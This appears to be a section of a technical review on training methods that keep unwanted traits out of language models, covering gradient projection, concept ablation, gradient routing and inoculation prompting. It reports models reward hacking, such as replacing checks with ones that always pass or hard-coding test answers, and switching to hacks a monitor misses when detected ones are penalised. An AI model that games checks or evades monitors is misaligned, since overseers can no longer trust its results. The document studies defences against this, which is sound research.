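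Unwanted features can return a third way, through other layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers. One classifier in each pair trained on clean images. The other shared some of its blocks (in one test, only one of six) and trained the rest on images containing a shortcut, such as a background that gives away the label. They compared the two classifiers' errors on clean images to measure how much each block contributed to the harm. Across three image sets and four architectures, no single block accounted for all of it. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, and deeper layers mostly lost the features that would have worked on clean images. These results suggest that an edit at one layer will miss part of the problem. They don't show that blocking a layer moves the learning elsewhere, because the study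 measured where shortcuts form in ordinary training.

### Removing the component and reversing it

Grant and colleagues ran the most direct test of gradient projection. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with low-rank adapters on 4,681 responses written in an "evil" persona, for one epoch of 147 updates. Each run edited the gradient at the output of all 28 transformer blocks and at every token. One edit removed the gradient's component along the persona vector. Another, the sign-reversing rule from the previous section, forced that component to attenuate the trait, and a third forced it to amplify the trait. A judge model then scored 200 answers from each fine-tuned model for evil and for coherence, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

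| Training data | Edited direction | No edit | Component removed | Forced to attenuate | Forced to amplify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Persona vector | 90.0 (89.4) | 89.6 (89.5) | 0.5 (81.8) | 96.1 (31.0) |
| Evil | Random vector | 90.0 (89.4) | 90.2 (89.1) | 91.5 (88.3) | 91.8 (88.8) |
| Normal | Persona vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 (47.5) |

*Evil scores after one epoch without any other defence, with coherence in brackets.*

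Removing the component had almost no effect. McGrath's explanation, that a projection at a middle layer fails because later layers pick up the trait, doesn't cover this result, because every block had the projection and the model still acquired the trait. The remaining possibilities include that the model came to read the existing representation more strongly, that it used other directions for the same persona, and that training changed activations along v indirectly. As the previous section showed, a gradient perpendicular to v can still move an activation along v in a deep network. The optimiser, AdamW, may also have restored some of what the projection removed. The evil scores don't show which of these happened.

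Removing the component is a much smaller edit than reversing it, so the 0.5 does not prove that the component controls the trait or that removing it should have done more. Suppose four tokens with similar inputs have components of +5, −4, +3 and −3 along the persona vector. These nearly cancel, so removing them takes away a net push of only 1 toward the trait. Forcing every component to attenuate the trait gives a total of −15, and forcing every one to amplify it gives +15. At layer 20, the average cosine between the descent vector and the persona vector was only 0.0122 before training, so the net push along the vector was small compared with the rest of the gradient.

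The sign-forcing runs therefore add a training signal that is largely absent from the data. Forced amplification on normal data produced a score of 97.7, even though ordinary responses contain nothing evil to learn. The runs do show that a sustained push along the persona vector at every layer changes the trait in the expected direction. The random vectors rule out a general effect of tampering with the gradient.

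In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model fits the data, but a rule that fixes the sign at every token keeps pushing in the same direction. When Grant and colleagues continued the attenuating edit for three epochs, the training loss fell to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61, and the evil score and coherence both ended at zero. The average activation along the persona vector went from −22.8 to −859.8, whereas undefended training had moved it only to −16.8.

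The experiment tested removal on one blatant trait, present throughout the training data, in one model with adapters, so the failure may not generalise. The incentive to learn the trait was about as strong as it could be. McGrath had predicted that projection would fail "eventually", and in the two-weight model blocking slowed learning about thirtyfold. In this experiment there was hardly any sign of delay after one epoch, though a modest delay could have gone undetected because scores were near the top of the scale. Projection might still delay learning with a subtler trait or a shorter run.

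*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives independent support, using a different model and several directions at once. Projecting its persona subspace out of the weight gradient left broad misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the edit. In the reverse experiment, which kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, misalignment still reached 11.5%. Updates inside the subspace were therefore enough to produce a good part of the misalignment, but removing them made no measurable difference, as expected if training can reach the same behaviour in several ways.

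The choice of directions matters too. The same paper built a second subspace from the weight changes of three models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Blocking weight updates in that subspace during a new fine-tune lowered the model's relative preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats (units of log-probability), compared with 0.15 for a random subspace of the same size. The effect was at the edge of statistical significance, and the judged rate of misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request. Blocking weight updates can therefore have an effect if the engineer finds the directions that training uses, but in this case the effect was small.

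### A linear model of removal and return

Fel and colleagues worked out the mathematics for the other edit, removal in the forward pass, in a two-layer linear network. The inputs are a vector of core features x and one unwanted feature q, all scaled to unit variance. The first layer computes the activation z = Cx + kq, where C is a matrix and the vector k is the network's representation of q. The second layer, or head, reads the activation with a vector w. Training has already finished, and the network uses q. An engineer then finds the unit vector a along which the network represents q, projects it out, and continues training every weight. The prediction becomes

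$$\hat y = w^{\top}P\,(Cx + kq),\qquad P = I - aa^{\top}.$$

With δ for the prediction error and E for the average over the data, gradient flow gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot w &= -P\,\big(C\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x] + k\,\mathbb{E}[\delta q]\big),\\
\dot C &= -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^{\top},\\
\dot k &= -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta q].
\end{aligned}$$

Every right-hand side is perpendicular to a, so the old representation of q and the part of the head that read it stay frozen. But k can grow in other directions, at a rate equal to the product of two quantities that are both large from the start. The first is Pw, the part of the head that remains after the projection, without which the network could not read the core features. The second is the correlation between the error and q. This correlation was zero in the trained network, but if q is independent of the core features, deleting q's contribution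 βq from the prediction changes the correlation to −β.

The first step, of size η, therefore restores η‖Pw‖²β of the network's dependence on q. If Pw has length 1 and η is 0.01, one step recovers 1% of what the projection removed. In the earlier two-path example, path B grew slowly from tiny weights because each weight's growth depended on the size of the other. Here the growth of k doesn't depend on k, so even a perfect removal doesn't slow its initial growth. The new copy of q lies along Pw, the direction through which the head reads the core features. In this sense the concept first moves to another direction and then, with enough training, returns in full.

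Removing the projection at that point also restores the frozen original, as with the ablated path A earlier, so the network depends on q with strength 2β.

Dependence on q returns only if the error correlates with q. If q never helped with the task, β is zero and the dependence does not return. If q overlaps with the core features, the network can recover some of the lost performance by relying on those instead. Fel and colleagues solve this case with the growth rates held constant. At first the network puts weight on both q and the correlated core features, and only later moves the weight on the core features back to q. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping between the two phases leaves 2% of the extra loss and 53% of the original dependence on q. An uncorrelated feature would be back at 86% by the time the loss had recovered equally far. With a correlation of 0.5, the same formulas give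 62%, compared with 67% for an uncorrelated feature, so stopping early gains little. They therefore suggest that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, where runs are long.

The same equations allow a comparison of the two kinds of removal in a model that represents the unwanted feature but does not yet use it, which is closer to fine-tuning. Let k = a, let w have no component along a, and suppose the core features are already fitted. Ordinary training then starts to use q at the rate (1 + ‖w‖²)β. The 1 comes from the head learning to read the existing representation, and the ‖w‖² comes from the first layer learning to write q along w, which the head already reads. Gradient projection starts at the same rate, because the gradient at z is δw, which has no component along a to delete. Forward-pass removal starts at ‖w‖²β, because the head no longer receives the existing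 representation. If ‖w‖² is 0.1, this is one eleventh of the ordinary rate. With enough training, all three runs end up fully dependent on q.

#### What changes when the projection follows the concept

If the concept moves, an engineer can recompute its direction and project again. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network with a nonlinear block on either side of the projection. The best possible accuracy was 79% with the unwanted feature and 61% without it. With a fixed projection, a linear probe could read the feature perfectly again within 100 steps. When they recomputed the direction every 20 steps, each new projection removed the new copy of the feature, and accuracy after each projection stayed near 61% for a few hundred steps. By step 800, accuracy had returned to about 79% because the network had started to encode the feature nonlinearly, which the projection could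 not remove.

They then removed the nonlinear block above the projection, leaving a linear head. This network could not recover through a nonlinear encoding, but it did worse than a network that had never had the feature. Each new copy of the unwanted feature shared a direction with the core features, so each projection removed some of both. After about 600 steps, accuracy had fallen to chance.

The method can fail even before any retraining if it removes the wrong direction. A probe's direction best detects a concept, but it may differ from the direction the activation moves when the concept changes. In the same network, the cosine between the two was between 0.27 and 0.52, and projecting out the probe's direction left the feature fully readable and accuracy unchanged. The difference of means used for persona vectors estimates the direction of change, as long as the two sets of examples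 differ only in the concept.

Drift also occurs in a full-sized image model. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2 to classify birds from photographs in which the background always matched the class, with a penalty on using the background. When the penalty was fixed to the original background direction, the model's representation of the background moved away from that direction. Recomputing the direction every 100 steps kept the penalty aligned with the representation. How often the direction needs to be recomputed depends on the learning rate and on how much the model could still lower its loss by using the background.

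### Removing the direction in the forward pass

Researchers working on concept erasure had been developing such projections since at least 2020, mostly to stop a linear classifier from recovering an attribute like gender from a fixed representation. In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning and called the method concept ablation fine-tuning. They chose unwanted directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They projected these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, then evaluated the model without the projection. Drake and Eberstadt report that the directions from principal component analysis cut emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that the method cut it about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

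Gradient projection still lets later layers learn to read v more strongly. Removing v from the activations during the forward pass also makes those layers' gradient along v zero, so training strengthens neither the writing nor the reading of the trait through v. In the two-weight model, this freezes both b and u. When the engineer stops removing v, the path through it is as weak as it was before fine-tuning.

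The projection doesn't remove the incentive to learn the trait, and the linear model predicts that the trait will come back by another route. Whether it does depends on what else would fit the data. A model can fit insecure code by becoming malicious in general, or by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before. Drake and Eberstadt describe the malicious persona as a shortcut that lowers the loss, and they have some evidence that training can succeed without it. Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with adapters trained on insecure code, but only 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning on the same data. If the narrow solution fits as well as the broad one, learning it removes the incentive to learn the persona. The projection then only has to make training favor the narrow solution, which is much easier than suppressing a trait that the data require.

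*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested forward-pass removal on a harder case, the harmful-advice data, where the bad character is plain in every answer. Deleting four directions at each of three layers during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting random directions left it at 27.5%. Applying the same projection after ordinary fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment, so most of the benefit must come from what the projection does during training. The linear theory would suggest that, with long training, the model would rebuild the persona in its 45 other layers, but it did not do so during this run.

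But the model also stopped giving the harmful advice it was being trained on. A score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero, whereas the weight-gradient projection had left it at 0.82. That is a failure if the goal is to keep the narrow skill and lose the persona. A harmless fine-tune under the same projection did learn its task, so the projection had not disabled learning in general. The paper warns that the narrow score and the misalignment score come from the same judgement of how aligned an answer is, so the drop is partly a result of how the narrow behaviour is measured. The comparison between the two projections is also imperfect, because the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the weight-gradient runs only two.

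A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) found that training on vulnerable code labelled "DO NOT USE" taught models to produce it. Setting four sparse-autoencoder features to zero during generation left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, while setting them to zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the reported rates are consistent with only about 30 outputs per condition, so this is only weak additional evidence.

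Unlike forward-pass removal, steering away from a trait subtracts a fixed amount of the vector from the activations during training. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while fully fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Over three training runs at each size, steering increased misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Subtracting random vectors did not raise the rate. The two-weight model behaves the same way. With ε = −0.4, the later layer starts with an activation of −0.2, so training has to make up the subtracted amount as well as the original shortfall. Training ends with u = 1.26 and b = 1.19, and once the subtraction stops, the trait stands at 1.50, 50% stronger than in the data.

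Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction helps when the persona is a shortcut to some other task, as with insecure code, and backfires when the persona is part of what the data openly teach. The 0.0% result on harmful advice counts against the second claim, at least for projection. Projection sets the component along v to zero however large it was, so training cannot lower the loss by making earlier layers write more of v, as it can after a subtraction. The two experiments also differed in model size and in whether they trained adapters or all the weights, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from using projection instead of subtraction.

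## Gradient masks that choose where a feature is learned

Projecting a trait out of the gradient fails when the network can lower its loss by learning the trait somewhere else. Gradient routing lets the network learn the unwanted feature, but uses a mask to confine most of that learning to chosen parameters, which engineers delete before deployment. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* at the research programme MATS. Gradient routing is the strongest case for intervening on updates, because it leaves the loss unchanged and does not have to stop the network from learning a feature that lowers it.

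### A weight on every edge

Backpropagation treats a network and its loss as a graph. Each node is a computed quantity, and each edge carries a node's output v into a later node u. The chain rule gives the gradient at v as a sum over all the nodes that v feeds. Cloud and colleagues multiply each term of that sum by a weight α, which the user can set separately for every edge and every datapoint zᵢ:

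$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u\,\in\,\mathrm{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\;\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\;\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}.$$

The recursion starts with the value 1 at the loss. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting an α to 0 blocks the gradient along that edge. For example, if v feeds two nodes that contribute 0.3 and −0.1 to its gradient, its ordinary gradient is 0.2, and blocking the first edge changes it to −0.1. The forward pass stays the same, so each example's loss does too.

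In practice the masks cover a few layers and consist of ones and zeros. A stop-gradient is enough to implement them. If a layer produces the activation a, the program replaces it with

$$m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{sg}(a),$$

where m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and sg is the stop-gradient. The sum equals a whatever the mask is, but gradient flows back only through the entries where m is 1.

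To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure they call expand, route, ablate:

1. Add new neurons to chosen layers of an untrained network.
2. Train the network. On examples labelled as containing the unwanted feature, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers to zero or even below it, so that the new neurons do the learning. Let all other examples update everything.
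3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on wanted data to repair the damage.

A mask on activations distorts the updates of earlier layers and, like gradient projection, still lets the weights that take those activations as input learn. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) therefore masks the parameters' gradients instead. Its method, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then zeroes those for parameters outside the chosen region. In an experiment on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the older activation mask slowed training so much that the final model roughly matched a data-filtered model a fifth of the way through its run.

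### How a region absorbs a feature

Anyone who could label every example of the unwanted feature could simply discard those examples. Routing is meant for the more usual case in which the labels cover only some of them. Unlabelled examples update the whole network, so they might be expected to teach the feature to the parameters that will remain after the deletion. Cloud and colleagues found less of this than expected and proposed an explanation called absorption:

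1. The labelled examples build the feature in the chosen region.
2. The region also takes part in the forward pass on unlabelled examples, so the network already predicts them better and their loss falls.
3. With less error left to correct, those examples send a weaker gradient toward the feature to the rest of the network, which learns less of it.

The earlier model, in which paths A and B both carry the trait, can be used to estimate the size of the effect. Suppose half of the examples are labelled. Labelled examples update only A, while unlabelled ones update both paths, so B learns at half speed. Training stops when the shared error reaches zero, with A contributing 0.61 and B 0.39. Deleting A then leaves the trait at 0.39. If the engineer had discarded the labelled examples instead of masking their updates to B, the unlabelled ones would still have driven the output to 1.

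Absorption requires the region to be active on the unlabelled examples. If A were switched off for those examples, B would grow to produce the whole trait, as it did when A was ablated. Cloud and colleagues found a similar limit in DEMix, an older design that sends each kind of data through its own expert module. Deleting the expert for the unwanted data removed the capability only when every example was labelled.

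A mask on updates can therefore change the gradient that the rest of the network receives. As in the earlier case where B was frozen while A learned, B ends up with no incentive to learn the trait, even though the loss landscape is unchanged. Reshaping the landscape is also meant to remove that incentive, so it is hard to separate the two approaches sharply.

Like other edits to the update, routing has the drawback that its updates can fail to be the gradient of any function. The earlier result that a constant mask gives ordinary descent on a slice does not apply, because routing's mask differs from one datapoint to the next. Let L₁ be the loss on labelled examples and L₂ the loss on unlabelled ones. A follows the gradient of L₁ + L₂, and B follows the gradient of L₂ alone. The mixed derivatives of these two updates differ by ∂²L₁/∂A∂B, which is generally not zero when A and B feed the same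 output, so the updates fail the symmetry test. In the two-path example, the total loss still falls throughout because the mask only slows B down. It could rise if the gradients of L₁ and L₂ with respect to B pointed in opposite directions.

The evidence that absorption happens in language models is suggestive. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradient for the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. Tokens like "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became aligned with the same coordinate, although the mask did not apply to them. Shilov and colleagues examined gradients directly in a model that had learned to keep Spanish in a small region of its parameters. With all masks off, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in that region than English text. But parameters outside the region received updates of similar size from both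 languages, whereas absorption should have made the Spanish updates small. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

### The first experiments

In small experiments in 2024, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees, which made up 20% of the data. Their main result was that when some of these stories had no label, routing removed the ability more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled ones, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories. When all the forest stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best.

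A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed 20 tokens related to virology into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss on virology papers by 1.69 nats, but raised it by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The increase was larger for virology only after brief fine-tuning on web text and then 20 steps on two virology papers, which left the loss 0.18 nats above its original value on virology and 0.03 above on web text. Retraining on two papers is a weak test of whether the knowledge is gone, so this experiment is better evidence of how much damage the early method did than of how well it removed virology.

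### Pretraining with incomplete labels

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a feature a model still learns outside the region reserved for it. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They switched this region off for examples known to be English, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they deleted the region and compared the model's loss on Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish.

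In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, two languages are easier to separate than most pairs of capabilities, and all of these models are tiny.

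The biology experiment was harder. It used a 254-million-parameter model and labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns a topic to a whole article and so misses biology in articles on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38%, for example, means ordinary training would reach the same loss with 38% less computation.

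| | Selective gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute penalty on biology (higher is better) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Compute penalty on neighbouring subjects | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Compute penalty on general knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology | 350 | 325 | 350 |

*The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because they spend the freed computation on more general text.*

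Masking removed the most biology knowledge and reduced performance in neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but it was the only method that made general training less efficient. It was about as hard to reverse as filtering, whereas a model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, relearned biology in 50 steps. This is good evidence that deleting the region removed most of the knowledge instead of only suppressing it.

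*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. The method adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer, so that a developer can train one model and delete different modules for different users. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The mask was only partial, since text on these subjects also updated the shared parameters about half of the time. With complete labels, the single run still came close to five separate runs on filtered data, both in capabilities and in resistance to fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject. Training low-rank adapters on top of a filtered model also came close, so there is little reason to prefer routing when labels are complete.

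Routing's advantage appeared when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. They expressed each model's loss on the removed subjects as the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach that loss. Routing scored 0.60, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. General text accounts for some of the 0.60, because it teaches a model much of what it needs to predict specialist text. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic left out of its training data. Roland and colleagues attribute routing's advantage to absorption, though they did not test this directly.

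### Routing reward hacks into parameters that can be deleted

Incomplete labels are more dangerous in reinforcement learning because the model's own behaviour determines which examples it trains on. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. A monitor can flag some hacks, but if each flag lowers the reward, training may favour hacks that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the flags only to choose which parameters to update.

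Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Unflagged responses update both adapters, while flagged responses update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as a kind of reward. In the two-path example, the same doubling would reduce what B learns from 0.39 to 0.33. The Adam optimiser divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which would partly undo these adjustments, so GRAFT computes that estimate from the unmasked gradient.

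Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the program that checks it. The monitor detected only one of three known hacks, in which the model replaces the check with one that always passes. During training, the model used this hack in up to 38% of its responses. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it hacked in 1.6% of responses, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning began. When hacking was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before. Training and deleting the same adapters without routing left a hack rate of about 22%. With a penalty on flagged responses, the model stopped using the hack that the monitor detected and used another in about 26% of responses.

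This result doesn't depend on absorption. The hacks the monitor missed never became common during training, presumably because the model was already earning the reward with the hack the monitor recognised. Toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model are a better test, because in some of them the model produced both detected and undetected hacks throughout training. Deleting the forget adapter removed the undetected hacks too. Absorption could explain this, but so could a simpler process. If the forget adapter already makes an undetected hack likely, the hack produces only small updates anywhere in the network, which is also the idea behind inoculation prompting. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory runs, they did not find the clear separation of gradient sizes between adapters that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

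Their largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and a fifth of those had labels. When a prompt told the models to hack, the routed model hacked on none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30%, and one with unrouted adapters on about 80%. Without that prompt, the hacking rate was below about 5% for nearly every method, and the unrouted adapters solved more tasks than the routed ones. Each method had a single training run, so the experiment gives strong evidence of an effect only when the model is told to hack.

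#### An outside test

Alex Cloud, who now works at Anthropic, is an author of all four of these papers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) provides an independent check, since it used GRAFT as a baseline for its own method. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports. The training answers also included historical background, a desirable trait that the finished model was supposed to keep.

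Routing put the harmful trait in the forget adapter, as intended. On a scale from 0 to 1, the danger of the models' sports advice was about 0.87 with the forget adapter attached and between 0.08 and 0.11 without it. No prompt brought the trait back on the sports and finance tasks, not even prompts found by an automated search that used the models' gradients. At most 2.5% of answers to those prompts were both dangerous and believable. Every harmful example was labeled, however, so this test does not show how well GRAFT works when labels are missing.

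The desirable trait often disappeared along with the harmful one. After training on sports advice with GRAFT, Qwen included historical background in 89% of its answers, OLMo in 76% and Gemma in only 13%. With the competing method, the figures were 99%, 49% and 89%. GRAFT also failed in 3 of 17 combinations of model and task: one set of runs diverged, one forget adapter did not hold the trait, and one model wrote nonsense after the deletion. Africa and Holmes had a stake in the comparison and tuned only GRAFT's learning rate, so better settings might preserve the desirable trait more often. But on Gemma, no learning rate they tried kept it in more than 19% of the answers they used for tuning.

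### Labels, regions and entangled capabilities

Routing can work with incomplete labels, but only if what the region learns from the labelled examples carries over to those the labels miss. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, a model doing addition could earn extra reward by inserting words such as "indeed" and "actually". Routing eliminated the habit when the monitor detected "indeed" but not the other words. When the monitor detected the other words but not "indeed", the model still hacked the reward about 60% of the time after the region was deleted.

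Engineers must also choose the region before training, and some regions cannot specialise. Suppose two adapters add the matrices Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the same weight matrix W. The loss depends only on the sum W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, so its gradient is identical for both, and every unlabelled example changes both in the same way. Low-rank adapters approximate this case, and Ward and colleagues found that they localise behaviour less well than separate neurons, which have their own inputs, activations and outputs.

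A strict mask makes the unwanted capability harder to learn, which matters if trusted users are to have the complete model. Before deletion, the biology model of Shilov and colleagues had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because a few neurons and one attention head per layer had to learn the whole subject. A larger region and a looser mask reduced this penalty to 30%, but also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

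Entangled capabilities are a more basic obstacle, because two tasks may rely on the same internal features. Cloud and colleagues found that a network trained to compress and reconstruct only the handwritten digits 0 to 4 could also encode 5 to 9 well enough to reconstruct them accurately. To keep the two groups in separate halves of the code, they had to add a penalty on the size of the activations, which changes the loss as well as the updates. General biology and the knowledge needed for biological weapons overlap in a similar way. Deleting a feature that serves both harms the wanted capability, while keeping it leaves part of the unwanted one.

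Absorption can make this worse, because it applies to any feature that the region learns. In the sports experiment, the harmful answers also contained historical background, so the forget adapter learned to supply it. The clean answers then put less pressure on the retain adapter to learn it. This would explain some of Gemma's loss, but not why OLMo lost so little. To counteract such losses, GRAFT also trains the model with the forget adapter switched off, either on separate tasks where the model cannot hack or with a penalty on flagged responses. Omitting this step made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles but brought performance close to zero on two of the six toy tasks.

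The unchanged reward can also prevent the wanted behaviour from appearing at all. In one version of a sorting task, the model could earn reward by copying the unsorted list. It came to copy on every prompt, even where copying earned nothing, so it produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce. Deleting the forget adapter removed the copying but left a model that had not learned to sort. Penalising the copies that the monitor recognised worked slightly better, because it made sorting worth learning on more prompts.

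## Supplying the unwanted trait during training, by steering vector or by prompt

Gradient routing stores the unwanted trait in parameters that engineers later delete. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting instead supply the trait from outside the weights, through a steering vector or a prompt that engineers remove after training.

### The two procedures

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Grant and colleagues, who follow that recipe closely, carry it out like this:

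1. Put a set of questions to the model twice, once with a system prompt that begins "You are an evil assistant" and once with "You are a helpful assistant". Keep a question only if a judge model scores the first answer at 50 or more out of 100 for evil and the second below 50.
2. Compute each layer's persona vector v from the two sets of answers, by the same subtraction of means as in gradient projection.
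3. Fine-tune on the training data, but replace the activation h at one chosen layer with h + εv at every token. The vector stays fixed while the weights learn.
4. After training, stop adding the vector.

Since v is the average difference in activations between evil and ordinary answers, setting ε = 1 shifts every activation by that difference. Grant and colleagues mostly used ε = 2 at the 20th of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

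Two teams working separately published inoculation prompting in October 2025, under the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the request in the system prompt, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put it in the user's message. The procedure is otherwise the same:

1. Write a short instruction that requests the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
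2. Insert it into the prompt of every training example and leave the responses as they are.
3. Fine-tune in the ordinary way.
4. Use the finished model without the instruction.

Both methods require developers to know in advance which trait they want to keep out, but not to collect extra clean data or label the bad examples. When Wichers and colleagues added inoculation prompts to data without the unwanted behaviour, the models learned their tasks about as well as without them, though on one dataset they became worse at following instructions.

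### First results

Engineers can also suppress a trait by subtracting its vector while a trained model generates text, but this tends to damage other abilities. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared this method with steering during training, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. A model can learn such data narrowly, by storing the facts, or broadly, by becoming more willing to state things it does not know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. When each kind of steering was strong enough to hold hallucination at its original level, the model steered during training got 79% of the facts right, and the model steered afterwards got 37%.

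Tan and colleagues began with two harmless traits, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. After training with an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment by training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced broad misbehaviour from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacks, and answers expressing odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. By contrast, removing persona directions from the forward pass had eliminated a model's narrow behaviour as well.

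Wichers and colleagues studied training data that demonstrate a bad shortcut. In one test, every solution to a coding problem hard-coded the answer to the test shown in the prompt. They trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on these solutions, with prompts that asked for hard-coding. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, presumably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow a request from the bad solutions. Inoculation also reduced a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in maths, and hostility in replies to forum posts.

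The wording of the prompt can matter a lot. In the maths test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly elicits the behaviour before training. In four of their five cases, prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the coding test with Qwen2-7B, no prompt elicited any hacking before training, yet the inoculation prompts worked better than unrelated ones.

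Anthropic has used inoculation in production. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes, citing the company's risk reports, say Anthropic also used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas the supervised experiments he co-authored with Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones. Developers can write a specific prompt only if they already know how the model will cheat.

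### Steering and prompting on the same data

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on "evil" data of medium and heavy intensity. They fine-tuned for three epochs. For inoculation, they drew one of three prompts at random for each example. To make the comparison fair, they chose strengths at which both methods interfered about equally with a harmless lesson.

| Starting model | Training data | No defence | Steering | Three prompts |
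|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Medium | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Original | Heavy | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Already trained on medium data | Medium | 30.3 | 2.1 | 29.9 |
| Already trained on heavy data | Heavy | 91.4 | 30.4 | 90.7 |

*Evil scores from 0 to 100 after training, measured without the vector or the prompts.*

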